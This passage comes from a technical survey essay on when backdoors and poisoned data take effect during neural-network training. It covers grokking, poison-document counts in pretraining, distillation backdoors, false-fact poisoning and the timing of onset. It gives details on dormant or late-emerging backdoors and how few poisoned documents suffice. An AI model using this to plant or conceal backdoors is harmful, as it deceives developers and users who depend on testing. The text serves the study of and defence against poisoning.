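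The theory supports the claim that networks can detect triggers using few resources, but it doesn't cover when they learn to do so, because Seddik and Seddik calculate the weights that minimise the loss and not the path that training takes to reach them. Their main results also assume that u already points towards the trigger. In a model with many inputs, a random starting direction barely overlaps with the trigger, and β depends on that overlap. When they trained all the weights by gradient descent, the overlap reached between 60% and 95% of its maximum, so the model can find the right direction. But if turning u towards the trigger took a long time, the detector could use few resources and still appear late.

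### When a stronger trigger works less well

If easier poison always made a better backdoor, attackers would use the strongest trigger they could in the training data. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, show that this can fail. They fix the strength of the trigger at test time, as an attacker might have to do with a sticker on a stop sign, and vary only its strength α in the training data. For a linear model trained with squared loss, the weight that the model learns to place on the trigger direction is approximately

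weight on trigger = Aα / (B + Cα²)

where A, B and C are positive numbers that depend on the data and the poisoning rate, but not on α. For small α the weight grows in proportion to α. For large α the squared term dominates and the weight shrinks roughly as 1/α. The peak is at α = √(B/C). By this formula, a training trigger four times as strong as the best one leaves the model with only 47% of the peak weight.

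A model needs little weight on a very strong signal. If the trigger in the training images is very strong, even a small weight gives the planted answer, but that weight has little effect on the weaker trigger used at test time. Under logistic loss, which is common in classification, the gradient also shrinks as the model favours the planted label more strongly. If m is the margin by which the score favours that label, the loss is log(1 + e^(−m)) and the size of its slope is 1/(1 + e^m). An undecided example, with m = 0, has a slope of 0.5, while one with m = 5 has a slope of about 0.007 and so changes the weights roughly 75 times less.

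Flynn and colleagues found the same peak in a ResNet-18 trained on two CIFAR-10 classes with 5% of the data poisoned, averaged over 25 runs. Clean accuracy also rose as the training trigger became stronger, because the model used less of its capacity on the poisoned images.

The poison that is easiest to fit therefore does not always make the most effective backdoor. Past the peak, a stronger training trigger makes the poisoned examples easier to fit but the attack less effective. This weakens the link between how quickly the poison is learned and how well the backdoor works, but it does not produce a late backdoor. Like the theory of trigger detectors, this result describes finished models and does not show when in training the backdoor appears.

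### Poisons that keep pace with clean data

The clearest exception to fast learning is contrastive learning, which trains image networks without labels. The network learns to represent two altered versions of the same picture similarly and different pictures differently. A developer then trains a classifier on those representations. In *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, Li, Pang and colleagues (2023) poisoned 1% of the training data in three image collections and compared this method with ordinary training on labels.

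When training used labels, the loss on poisoned images fell faster than the loss on clean ones, and for some triggers it dropped to nearly zero in the first few epochs. In contrastive learning, the two losses fell at a similar pace across all three methods and all three datasets. The attacks still worked, with success rates for one type of trigger ranging from 61.5% to 98.3% on the two CIFAR datasets and from 42.4% to 48.1% on ImageNet100, which has larger and more varied photographs.

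Li and colleagues attribute the difference to what the network learns from a poisoned image. With labels, the trigger alone is enough to predict the planted answer, so the network can ignore the rest of the picture. Without labels, the network learns about the trigger and the picture's content from the same poisoned images, and the two tasks become entangled, so the trigger's link to its target is still consistent but no longer provides a shortcut.

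This means fast fitting is not a universal sign of poison, but poisoned examples learned at the same pace as clean data are not learned late. If the losses on poisoned and clean images fall together, the model has fitted the poisoned images by the time the average loss is low. The contrastive loss also contains no target label. It can fall before or after the trigger starts making the model assign new images to the attacker's chosen class, so the loss curve can't show when that effect begins.

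The order seems to reverse in language models that write code. In *Defending Code Language Models against Backdoor Attacks with Deceptive Cross-Entropy Loss*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models on data that taught them to insert a security hole or an endless loop when a trigger was present. The models first learned the main patterns in the training data and became sensitive to the trigger only as training went on. This contradicts the third premise, unless the clean task was easier for these models. That is plausible, because a pretrained code model already knows much of what the clean examples teach, while an image classifier trained from scratch has to learn both tasks.

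Yang and colleagues' explanation is that the loss function gives a poisoned example a stronger effect on training once the model has learned the clean task. The loss on a token is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave it. As the model gets better at the clean task, it may give the planted output a lower probability, which raises the loss on the poisoned example, without limit as p approaches zero. When p falls from 0.1 to 0.001, the loss rises from 2.3 to 6.9, and the size of its slope with respect to p grows from 10 to 1,000.

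The true increase in pull is probably much smaller. A network computes raw scores and then converts them into probabilities, and the slope of the loss with respect to the correct token's raw score has size 1 − p, which rises only from 0.9 to 0.999 in the same example. Unbounded loss alone therefore does not explain why the trigger was learned second. The order is still evidence that the usual pattern in image classifiers does not automatically hold for fine-tuned language models. However, a trigger learned after the main patterns is not necessarily learned late in training.

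### Attacks that nobody designed to be late

The attacks in these comparisons were built to succeed often, with little poison and triggers that are hard to notice. Their designers had no reason to slow down learning, and in most cases a slower attack would have looked worse. A survey of successful attacks therefore contains mostly poisons that are learned quickly, whether or not slow ones are possible. This has changed somewhat since *Anti-Backdoor Learning* based a defence on fast learning, which gives attackers a reason to make their poison slower to learn.

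The poisoning rate creates a further bias. Average loss includes the loss on the poisoned examples, so it sets a limit on how badly the model can be doing on them:

average loss on poisoned examples ≤ average training loss / share of poisoned examples

Suppose average training loss is considered low once it reaches 0.1. If 10% of the examples are poisoned, their average loss can then be at most 1, which means the model already gives the planted label a typical probability of at least 37%. The model must therefore do most of its fitting of the poisoned examples before average loss is low. This follows from arithmetic, so it would be true of any attack. The nine loss curves in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* all come from runs with 10% poison, so they could have shown the model learning poisoned images later than clean ones, but not a large set of poisoned images still unfitted once average loss was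 low.

At a poisoning rate of 0.5% the limit rises to 20, which is no real constraint, since a loss of 20 corresponds to a probability of about two in a billion. Four of the six attacks that *Anti-Backdoor Learning* tested at that rate succeeded nearly 100% of the time on CIFAR-10. Late fitting is arithmetically possible at rates this low, and the combined push from the poisoned examples is also weakest there.

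## Whether a behaviour can appear after training loss is low

A behaviour can appear after average training loss is low in at least two ways. The average can be low even though the model has not yet fitted a small group of examples. Or the model can memorise the poisoned examples individually and learn the trigger as a general rule only much later. This delayed generalisation is called grokking, and researchers have observed it mostly in small networks trained on arithmetic.

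### Poison hidden in the average

Suppose 1% of the training examples are poisoned, and the model gives the planted answer a probability of only 1% on each of them. Their loss is −ln(0.01), or about 4.6. If the clean examples have an average loss of 0.03, the overall average is

0.99 × 0.03 + 0.01 × 4.6 ≈ 0.030 + 0.046 = 0.076

A developer training an image classifier would probably consider an average loss of 0.076 low, even though the poisoned examples account for about 60% of it. When the model eventually fits those examples, the average falls by 0.046. A ten-class classifier that guesses at random has a loss of 2.3, so this fall would take up 2% of the height of a chart of the whole run. With 0.1% of the examples poisoned, it would take up 0.2%.

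Training accuracy and the loss on individual examples would reveal more. Accuracy would stay near 99%, and the poisoned examples would be among those with the highest loss. But ordinary labelling mistakes produce the same results, so a developer who expects some noise in the dataset may not look further.

The arithmetic shows only that late fitting would be easy to miss if it happened. The closest evidence that it does happen comes from the slow BadNets runs in *BackdoorBench*, but these do not show that average loss was already low when the model fitted the poison.

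### Why the weights keep changing at low loss

Even when the average loss is low, examples the model has not fitted can still produce large gradients, because each example's gradient depends on its own loss. For the poisoned examples above, the size of the slope of the loss with respect to the planted answer's raw score is 1 − 0.01 = 0.99, close to its maximum of 1. For a clean example with a loss of 0.03, the slope with respect to the correct answer's raw score is about 0.03 in size. The poisoned 1% of examples therefore contributes about a quarter of the total size of these slopes. Once the loss on clean examples falls to 0.01, the poisoned 1% contributes as much as the other 99% combined.

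The same calculation makes a long delay harder to explain. As the model fits the clean data, the poison's share of the gradient grows, so a consistent poison should soon be the main thing left to learn. *Revisiting Backdoor Threat in Federated Instruction Tuning from a Signal Aggregation Perspective* (2026) similarly assumes that, when training is spread across many participants, the backdoor's gradient strengthens, peaks while the model is learning the trigger, then shrinks towards zero. For the poison to remain unlearned long after the model has fitted the clean data, something has to interfere with learning it, such as random image alterations that damage the trigger.

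Training continues to change a model even after it has fitted every example. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (Nanda, Chan et al., 2023) points out that the usual classification loss never reaches exactly zero, so the model can always lower it by becoming more confident. Weight decay also shrinks the weights whatever the loss is. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a weight decay of 1, each weight shrinks by 0.1% per step and would lose 63% of its size in 1,000 steps if nothing opposed the decay.

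The choice of optimiser, the program that turns gradients into weight changes, matters too. van den Beemt, van Laarhoven and Loog (2026), in *Delayed Robustness Is Not Grokking*, describe how the popular Adam optimiser rescales small gradients. Leaving out a correction that matters only at the start of training, each weight moves by

step = η × m / (√v + δ)

where m is a running average of the gradient, v is a running average of its square, and δ is a tiny constant, normally 10⁻⁸. If a weight's gradient holds steady at 0.1, then m and √v are both 0.1 and the step is almost exactly η. If the gradient holds steady at 0.00001, m and √v shrink together and the step is still 99.9% of η. Gradients that keep changing sign partly cancel in m, so the rescaling mostly helps weak but consistent signals.

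### Grokking in modular arithmetic

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the phenomenon in *Grokking*. They trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, on modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like hours on a clock. For example, 9 + 5 = 2 modulo 12. They represented each number as an arbitrary symbol, so the network had to learn the relations between symbols from a sample of equations and then complete the rest.

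In the best-known run in "Grokking: Generalization Beyond Overfitting on Small Algorithmic Datasets", a network trained on half of all the equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of those right within 1,000 steps. Accuracy on the held-out half barely improved until step 100,000 and took almost a million steps to approach 100%. Before that improvement, the loss on the held-out half rose for a long time, so a developer would have seen what looked like ordinary overfitting.

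Nanda and colleagues worked out what happens inside such a network. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and repeating them for 40,000 epochs. The finished network represents each number as an angle on a circle, so that adding two numbers means combining two rotations. It scores each candidate answer c roughly by adding up terms of the form

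cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

for five different values of k. Every term reaches its maximum when c is the correct sum. With only one value of k, some wrong answers would score almost as well, but a wrong answer cannot do well on all five. When Nanda and colleagues deleted the components of the output that did not belong to this calculation, the loss fell by 70%. Deleting the calculation itself made the network perform worse than chance.

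They then traced the calculation back through training and divided the run into three phases:

1. **Memorisation, up to epoch 1,400.** Training loss fell quickly while test loss stayed high. The network was not yet using the circular calculation.
2. **Circuit formation, epochs 1,400 to 9,400.** Training and test loss both stayed flat, but the network gradually came to depend on the circular calculation for the training examples. Nanda and colleagues could tell because deleting it from the output did more and more damage.
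3. **Cleanup, epochs 9,400 to 14,000.** Weight decay removed the memorised answers, and test loss suddenly dropped.

For 8,000 epochs, the network was building a general rule while both loss curves stayed flat. *ILDR* (2026) also describes representations reorganising after training appears by standard measures to have converged. The deletion test worked only because Nanda and colleagues already knew what calculation the finished network used. A developer cannot design the equivalent test for a backdoor without knowing the trigger.

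### Why the general rule wins late

Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, explain the delay as a competition between two circuits, meaning two mechanisms inside the network that both give the right answers on the training data. One memorises and the other follows a general rule. The network minimises

total loss = prediction loss + (α/2) × (sum of squared weights)

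where α sets the strength of the weight decay. A circuit is efficient if it can give confident answers with small weights. Weight decay gradually favours the more efficient circuit, even when both fit the training data perfectly.

On this account, three conditions are enough for grokking: only the rule generalises, it is more efficient than memorisation, and the network learns it more slowly. Varma and colleagues switched the last two conditions on and off in a simple simulation. With all three in place, the rule began to grow significantly only around step 2,500 and then displaced memorisation. When the rule was less efficient than memorisation, it never grew. When the network learned the rule as fast as it memorised, test loss fell together with training loss.

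The amount of data matters because memorising another example requires larger weights, while a general rule already covers it. Varma and colleagues therefore predicted a critical dataset size at which the memorising and generalising circuits are equally efficient. They confirmed that a network trained near that size can stop at partial generalisation, with 83% test accuracy in one case. They also found "ungrokking", in which a network that had grokked returned to poor test accuracy after further training on a much smaller dataset.

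Experiments have given conflicting results on whether grokking requires weight decay. Nanda and colleagues saw no grokking without some form of regularisation (methods that discourage a network from memorising). Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, worked in place of weight decay in some of their runs. Yet Power and colleagues' million-step run used no weight decay. Nanda and colleagues suggest that spikes in training loss, which some optimisers cause, may have a similar regularising effect. Weight decay still helped in Power and colleagues' wider experiments, where it more than halved the data needed to generalise compared with most alternatives.

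An ability gained through grokking may not last, even if the training data stays the same. *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) reports that test accuracy fell substantially when training continued long after grokking. If backdoors behaved the same way, a checkpoint from the middle of a run could contain a backdoor that fades by the end.

### A data split that prevents grokking

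*Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues, 2026) explains grokking geometrically. It defines a low-loss region as the set of all weight settings that keep the loss on a given dataset below some threshold, so the training data and the validation data each have one. In this account, grokking happens when the two regions overlap only partly, and training first enters the part where only the training loss is low and later drifts into the overlap. *Omnigrok* (2022) had already attributed grokking to a mismatch between the training and test loss landscapes.

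The new account led Tian and colleagues to a way of preventing grokking by changing only how the examples are split between training and validation. When adding modulo 97, a + b and b + a have the same answer. A random half-and-half split often puts one of these in the training set and the other in the validation set. They kept each pair together, which gave 4,705 examples in one set and 4,704 in the other. The model, optimiser and amount of data were the same as before, but validation accuracy stayed low in all ten runs.

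Keeping both orderings of each pair together leaves the training set with less information about the task. A random half of the examples contains at least one ordering of about 75% of the pairs of different numbers, whereas the new split contains both orderings of only 50%. The number of training examples alone therefore cannot predict grokking. Other proposed warning signs also failed to predict it, since runs that never grokked still showed spikes in training loss and weak traces of the circular calculation.

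Part of this account is true by definition. A model with low training loss and high validation loss must be in one region and outside the other, so "misalignment" partly renames the gap it is meant to explain. Tian and colleagues could not measure the regions directly, so they tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. With more data, fewer combinations ended in pure memorisation, and more led the model to learn the training and validation examples together. None of the combinations in that test produced grokking. The altered split is stronger evidence because it changed the outcome while everything else stayed the same.

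### What a grokked backdoor would need

No published experiment appears to have demonstrated a grokked backdoor. The model would have to fit the poisoned examples, fail to produce the backdoor behaviour on unseen inputs with the trigger, and then produce it on them after more training on the same data.

The general trigger rule would have to be harder to learn than the individual examples. A fixed patch or phrase is too easy, since it is usually among the first things a network learns. In Tian and colleagues' terms, weights that fit the poisoned training images would nearly always work on unseen ones too. The trigger would need to depend on how several parts of the input relate to each other. An attacker gains little from such a trigger unless the aim is delay, since a simple one works sooner and more reliably. Badly assembled data could contain a complicated pattern like this by accident,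 though nobody has shown a network grokking one.

The amount of poisoned data would also have to fall within a limited range. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, networks trained on 10% or 20% of the addition pairs had not generalised after 40,000 epochs. Those trained on 30% to 50% generalised late, and those trained on 60% or more did so immediately. On one of Power and colleagues' tasks, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the wait for generalisation by 40% to 50%. At that rate, removing five points would make the wait roughly five to eight times as long. An attacker who doesn't know the developer's model or training schedule would find it hard to choose an amount within such a range. The poisoned examples would also have to be varied, because Tian and colleagues' split shows that examples which repeat the same information contribute less towards a general rule.

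Repeated passes over the training data give the model a chance to memorise it. Nanda and colleagues tested this on five-digit addition. A network trained on fresh random sums at every step never showed a gap between training and test loss. A network trained on only 700 sums memorised them first and grokked later. Image-classifier training and some fine-tuning runs repeat data in this way, but pretraining mostly does not.

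Finally, the run would need to continue long enough under some form of regularisation. Many developers use weight decay, but often much weaker than in the arithmetic experiments, and Nanda and colleagues found that weaker weight decay delays grokking. *Grokking in Linear Models for Logistic Regression* (Das, Vedantam and Lakshminarayanan, 2026) reports that networks in earlier papers took between 4 and 1,000 times as long to generalise as to fit their training data. If a model fits the poison in the second epoch of a ten-epoch fine-tuning run, it has time to generalise only if that ratio is 5 or less.

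Grokking is also weaker on more natural data. *Omnigrok* found it on handwritten digits, film reviews and molecules, but the effect was usually less dramatic and required a slightly non-standard set-up. Tian and colleagues describe a later replication on digits that used only 1,000 training images and multiplied the network's initial weights by nine. Of the common forms of training, many epochs on a small dataset come closest to the conditions for a grokked backdoor, and a single pass through web text is furthest from them.

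A delay can also be visible only on unusual inputs, as with a backdoor. Das and colleagues studied a linear classifier and found that its accuracy on ordinary test data rose along with its training accuracy, but its accuracy on test points close to the boundary between the two classes rose much later. A developer who tested only ordinary data would miss this delay. It happened because the classifier's constant term drifted away from its best value and then slowly returned. Late in training, the speed of this movement falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of steps so far, so a shift that takes 1,000 steps starting from step 1,000 would take 10,000 steps starting from step 10,000.

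### Delays during language-model pretraining

In *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*, Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar delay in models learning from ordinary text. They trained models of 35 million to 130 million parameters for 2,000 steps on about 200 million tokens. Every 100 steps, they tested whether the model gave a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "Raymond is selling this sketch" against "Raymond is selling this sketches".

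One study divided its test sentences by whether the key phrase, such as "this sketch" or "this sketches", appeared word for word in the training text. Across five grammatical patterns, the 60-million-parameter models reached 80% accuracy on sentences whose key phrase had appeared 100 to 900 steps before they did on the rest. Random divisions of the same sizes did not usually produce such a lag. Training loss fell smoothly throughout and did not show when the models were starting to generalise each pattern.

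This supports the view that average loss is a poor guide to individual abilities, but it is weak evidence for late onset. The experiment covers only the start of pretraining, when the loss is still falling. The comparison may also be confounded by word frequency. Phrases that appear in web text tend to be made of common words, which a model may handle better from the start whether or not it has memorised the phrase. Random divisions cannot rule this out, because they mix common and rare phrases. A stricter test would match the two groups for word frequency.

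### Delayed robustness

*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) seemed to show that something like grokking was common in ordinary image classifiers. Humayun and colleagues kept training networks long after test accuracy had levelled off, and tested them on adversarial examples, which are images with small changes designed to cause a mistake. For a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR-10, accuracy on these images began to rise after about 10,000 steps, and by 200,000 steps it was almost as high as on normal images. They called this "delayed robustness" and attributed it to a reorganisation of the network around its training examples.

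Van den Beemt and colleagues reproduced the rise but found that the networks were mostly not robust. The test used projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the loss with respect to the image to find changes that fool the network. If numerical errors corrupt that gradient, PGD fails to find such changes even when they exist.

Long training can cause such errors. As a network becomes more confident, the scores of the right and wrong answers move further apart. In 32-bit arithmetic, 1 + e⁻¹⁷ rounds to 1, so when the right answer scores about 17 points higher, the computer can calculate the loss as exactly zero. When the gap reaches about 104, e⁻¹⁰⁴ rounds to zero and the gradient for the wrong answer disappears. As gradients shrank in other runs, Adam enlarged the steps so much that training became unstable and many neurons stopped responding to any training image.

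When van den Beemt and colleagues used stronger attacks, the ResNets got almost none of the altered images right. In small networks trained on handwritten digits, the late rise disappeared entirely with 64-bit arithmetic or a more stable version of Adam, depending on the loss function. The unstable digit networks did keep some robustness, possibly because losing neurons had made them simpler. Van den Beemt and colleagues tested only digits and CIFAR-10. Humayun and colleagues also reported the effect in a small text model, so applying the explanation to text is an extrapolation.

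Late backdoors would need similar checks, because a backdoor's measured success rate could also jump if training became unstable or a numerical error affected the test. Before calling the jump late onset, a researcher should repeat the measurement with a different test and train a model on clean data for just as long. If the clean model's success rate jumps too, the poison is not the cause.

### Abrupt change and late change

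Behaviour can change abruptly at any point in training, though a sudden jump is easily mistaken for late onset. In Nanda and colleagues' five-digit addition experiment, a network trained on fresh sums at every step did not grok, but it learned individual digits of the answer in sudden jumps within the first few hundred steps. One jump, around step 270, did not show in the average loss because it overlapped with the end of another. Late onset can also be gradual, as when a success rate rises slowly over the second half of a run.

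The published result closest to a dormant backdoor also shows a clearly abrupt change. Fu, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *As Student Rollouts Continue, Visual Backdoors Keep Growing*, studied distillation, in which a student model learns from a teacher model. The attacker has backdoored the teacher so that it refuses to answer when an image contains a trigger, and has added some images with the trigger to the student's training data. During training, the student writes its own answers and the teacher supplies only its probabilities for each token, so the student never trains on a refusal written by the teacher.

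In one pair of models, with the trigger in 15% of the training images, the student's attack success rate stayed low at first and then rose to nearly 100% within 300 steps. Fu and colleagues attribute the jump to feedback. Training minimises a sum over possible tokens:

Σ student probability × log(student probability / teacher probability)

Each term depends on the student's own probability for that token. At first the student almost never refuses, so the teacher's preference for refusing has little effect. As refusals become slightly more likely, they have more influence on training, which makes them more likely still.

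The timing could also vary widely between runs with the same amount of poison. For another pair of models, with triggers in 7.5% of the images, Fu and colleagues report a mean success rate of 66.5% across three runs at step 400, with a standard deviation of 57.59 points. Those figures match two runs at about 99.75% and one at zero. If so, testing only the run at zero at step 400 would have missed the backdoor in the other two. But these measurements date the backdoor by training step rather than by when the loss became low, and the attack requires control of the teacher. They show that a backdoor can stay dormant and then emerge quickly, but not whether poisoned data alone can make it emerge late.

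## How the amount and order of poisoned data set the moment of onset

In pretraining, a backdoor can appear late simply because the model sees only a few poisoned documents at a time. If it has to train on a certain number of them before it learns the behaviour, the backdoor appears only once it has reached that number. Even a backdoor that is quick to learn may therefore appear near the end of a run. The largest poisoning experiments so far support this explanation, with some exceptions.

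### A number of documents, not a percentage

Souly and colleagues pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. Each had about 20 training tokens per parameter, so the largest model trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on double the usual amount of text. They ran each of these eight set-ups with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random, and repeated every run with three random seeds, which produced 72 models.

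The measure of the gibberish backdoor was perplexity, which is e raised to the average loss per token. A perplexity of 50 means the text is as hard to predict as a series of choices among 50 equally likely tokens. An attack counted as successful if adding the trigger to a prompt raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the rise exceeded 200 by the end of training at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

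The number of poisoned documents also determined when the backdoor began to work. Models of different sizes trained with the same number became backdoored at similar points in their runs, although the larger ones had by then seen far more clean text. When Souly and colleagues compared runs with different totals, the attack's success tracked how many poisoned documents the model had seen, more consistently in larger models.

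They found much the same in fine-tuning. GPT-3.5 Turbo learned to answer in German after a trigger more than 80% of the time once its training data contained between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the whole set held 1,000 examples or 100,000. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which they trained to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, they fitted the formula

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

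where n is the size of the training set and β is the number of poisoned examples. With 20 poisoned examples, the formula gives 61% for a set of 1,000 and 49% for a set of 100,000. A hundred times as much data therefore costs the attacker only 12 points. Halving the poison to 10 examples costs much more, with rates of 19% and 7%. Souly and colleagues caution that many other formulas would fit their results about as well.

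### Late onset or slow delivery?

Suppose a model needs to train on 200 poisoned documents before the backdoor works. This number is assumed, since the pretraining experiments show only that 250 were enough and 100 were not. If N documents are spread evenly through the run, onset comes at

fraction of run completed = 200 / N

Suppose a backdoor appears once the model has seen 200 poisoned documents. If the documents are spread evenly through training, the backdoor appears 40% of the way through with 500 documents and 80% of the way through with 250. With 100, it never appears. Scattering the documents at random changes the timing little, because the position of the 200th document out of 250 has a standard deviation of only about 2.5% of the run.

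The loss curve that Mircea and colleagues fitted to OLMo-7B comes within 2% of its final value about 69% of the way through training, so onset at 80% would come after the loss had flattened. A developer who tested the model at 70%, even with the right trigger, would find nothing. This would be because the model had seen only about 175 of the 200 poisoned documents it needed, not because it was slow to learn from them.

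Doubling the amount of poisoned data distinguishes between the two explanations. If onset is late because the poisoned documents arrive slowly, it moves from 80% of the run to 40%, and the model has still seen 200 of them by then. The results from Souly and colleagues fit this explanation.

An outsider could in principle delay a backdoor by planting fewer documents, but would risk planting too few. Luck also affects how many reach the training set. Web crawling or data curation may drop planted text, so Graf and colleagues stress the importance of estimating whether it gets in. If each attempt has a small and independent chance of success, an attacker aiming for 250 documents would typically get between 234 and 266 into the training set. With the assumed threshold of 200, this variation alone could put onset anywhere between 75% and 85% of the way through the run.

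### What a simple count leaves out

Each poisoned example has less effect when many of them share a batch. Souly and colleagues tested this on Pythia-6.9B, an open model with published intermediate checkpoints, using batches in which 10%, 25% or 50% of the examples were poisoned. The model needed more poisoned examples in total when a larger share of each batch was poisoned. The researchers suggest that the model needs a certain number of separate weight updates on poisoned data. This effect should matter little for a few hundred documents scattered through a web-scale corpus, since nearly every one would be the only poisoned document in its batch.

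The learning rate matters more. When Souly and colleagues lowered it to a sixteenth for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success rose from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5, which is slightly more than the square root of 16. A poisoned document that arrives late in a run, when the learning rate is low, should therefore contribute less than an early one.

The content of the poisoned documents also matters. In one of Hu and colleagues' tests on their 4-billion-parameter agents, poison that declared the planted behaviour had a success rate of 16.2% after fine-tuning, compared with 0.2% for poison that demonstrated it. Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can also strengthen a poison. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, the percentage of poisoned data matters more than the number of poisoned examples.

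*Hubble* (2025), a set of models built to study memorisation, also seems to contradict the constant count. The models have 1 or 8 billion parameters and were trained on 100 or 500 billion tokens, with passages such as book extracts and biographies inserted at known rates. How well a model memorised a passage depended on how often the passage appeared relative to the size of the corpus, so models trained on a smaller corpus were better at remembering a password that appeared once. Models could also forget passages that stopped appearing.

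A simple model of forgetting shows how both results could hold. Suppose that training on other text steadily erases what the model learned from each poisoned document. If N documents are spread evenly through the run, what remains at the end is

N × (1 − e^(−x)) / x

where x is the rate of forgetting times the length of the run. At x = 0.1, the model retains 95% of the exposure. In a run 20 times as long, x = 2 and it retains only 43%. Souly and colleagues saw no such loss across a 20-fold range of clean data. Either forgetting was slow, or their larger models made up for it by learning more from each document. Slow forgetting is plausible for a backdoor, because every poisoned document teaches the same rule, whereas a particular password has to be remembered separately.

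*Gaperon* (2025), a family of English-French models, provides further evidence that scattered poisoned data can work even when heavily diluted. Its developers added harmless triggers that make the models switch from English to French or German. Each poisoned sample appeared only once among trillions of training tokens, but the triggers still worked at a high rate.

### Poison placed early, late or throughout

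Souly and colleagues found that Pythia-6.9B did not become noticeably harder to poison as it trained on more clean data. They took the model at steps 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 of its 143,000-step run and trained each checkpoint on ten batches of entirely poisoned text. They used the same low learning rate each time, so that only the amount of earlier clean training differed. The attack success rate was high after four batches in all three cases. When they used each checkpoint's original learning rate instead, the attack took about the same number of batches, though the results at step 35,000 were noisier.

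A model that has completed 99% of its pretraining can therefore still learn a backdoor in a few steps. This is not late onset, because the poison was absent until then. The test was also too coarse to distinguish a model that needed 20 poisoned examples from one that needed 100, because each batch held 1,024 examples and four batches held 4,096.

A difference of that size did appear in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues placed the poisoned examples for Llama at the start of the training data, at the end, or shuffled throughout. Shuffling worked best. When placed at the end, 100 or more poisoned examples were very effective but 20 were not, even though 20 were enough to teach the backdoor at the start. The model needed fewer poisoned examples at the end when it trained on 1,000 examples in total instead of 10,000. Souly and colleagues have no firm explanation, but suggest that clean fine-tuning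 moves the weights to a place where the backdoor is harder to learn.

The runs with poison at the start come closest to a direct test of dormancy, because the model received enough poison early and then trained only on clean data. The backdoor worked immediately and then faded, with success falling almost to zero after 100,000 clean examples. These runs show no sign of a delayed effect.

Fading was slower in pretraining. After five fully poisoned batches at step 142,000, the attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps. Such a curve drops about as much between the 10th and 100th clean steps as between the 100th and 1,000th. How long a backdoor lasted also depended on how the poison was mixed in. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was stronger after 3,000 steps.

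Clean training also made the model respond more specifically to the trigger. Just after poisoning, the model sometimes switched to German for phrases that only resembled the trigger. With further clean training, it soon stopped responding to most of these phrases but still responded to the real trigger. A tester who can only guess at the trigger would therefore have the best chance of finding the backdoor shortly after the model learns it.

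### False facts that take hold suddenly

Steady exposure does not always produce steady change. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, continued the pretraining of Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 billion to 7 billion parameters, on texts about 52 well-established facts. Between 10% and 100% of the texts stated a plausible falsehood, for example that the tiger is the fastest animal. At checkpoints during the 12,000-step run, they computed

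preference = log(probability of the true answer) − log(probability of the false answer)

and counted a fact as flipped when this became negative.

The share of false answers rose with the share of poisoned data, from 5–9% at 10% poison to 27–33% at 50% and more than 55% at 90% or more. Within a run, however, the models' preferences tended to stay stable for a long time and then change quickly. When all the texts were false, a shift became visible after about 1,000 steps. Churina and colleagues conclude that the change is "not a smooth function of cumulative exposure" and that a false association stays latent until exposure reaches a critical level.

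Part of this abruptness could come from the measurement. If a preference falls steadily from +3 to −3, its sign still changes all at once. The regular checkpoints were 1,200 steps apart, so a gradual change could fall between two of them, although Churina and colleagues added extra checkpoints around the first flips. Later in training, poisoned models began to produce repetitive fragments when asked to justify their false answers, so some of the later changes may reflect general damage to the models.

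These experiments have no trigger, and they measure the timing of the flips in training steps, not relative to when training loss became low. They are still relevant because the poison was present from the start and some preferences did not change until much later. If backdoors behave the same way, a test shortly before the critical level would give little warning.

### A theory of slowly growing damage

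Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, give a mathematical reason why the influence of poison could grow during training. Near any checkpoint, the loss curves steeply in some directions of weight space and gently in others. In their approximation, a constant push from the poison moves the weights along a direction with curvature λ by an amount proportional to

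(1 − e^(−λT)) / λ

after training time T. In a steep direction, with λ = 1, the movement has practically reached its limit of 1 by T = 10. In a flat direction, with λ = 0.01, it is 9.5 at T = 10 and 63 at T = 100, on its way to a limit of 100. The poison therefore continues to move the weights in flat directions long after the steep ones have settled.

Halder and colleagues also trained models of 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters with different amounts of poison, and compared their perplexity on clean text with that of unpoisoned models. The relative increase approximately followed

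increase ≈ C × ε^a

where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens. If the loss depended smoothly on ε near its minimum, a would normally be 2, and doubling the poison would quadruple the damage. In their runs, a was not a whole number, and both a and C drifted as training went on. The theory gives different directions for the drift: a starts near 1 and falls towards 0 when the training and evaluation losses are badly mismatched, as in the smaller models, but rises above 1 when the mismatch is small. A measurement of how sensitive a model is to poison at one checkpoint therefore may not hold at the next.

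This is damage to ordinary performance rather than the success of a backdoor, and the theory describes gradual growth without a long dormant period. Applying the theory to language models also depends on assumptions about the curvature of the loss that Halder and colleagues have only partly tested. They also evaluated their models on held-out poisoned text, which would be more informative about onset, but their scaling curves use only clean text.

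### Control of the data order or the training code

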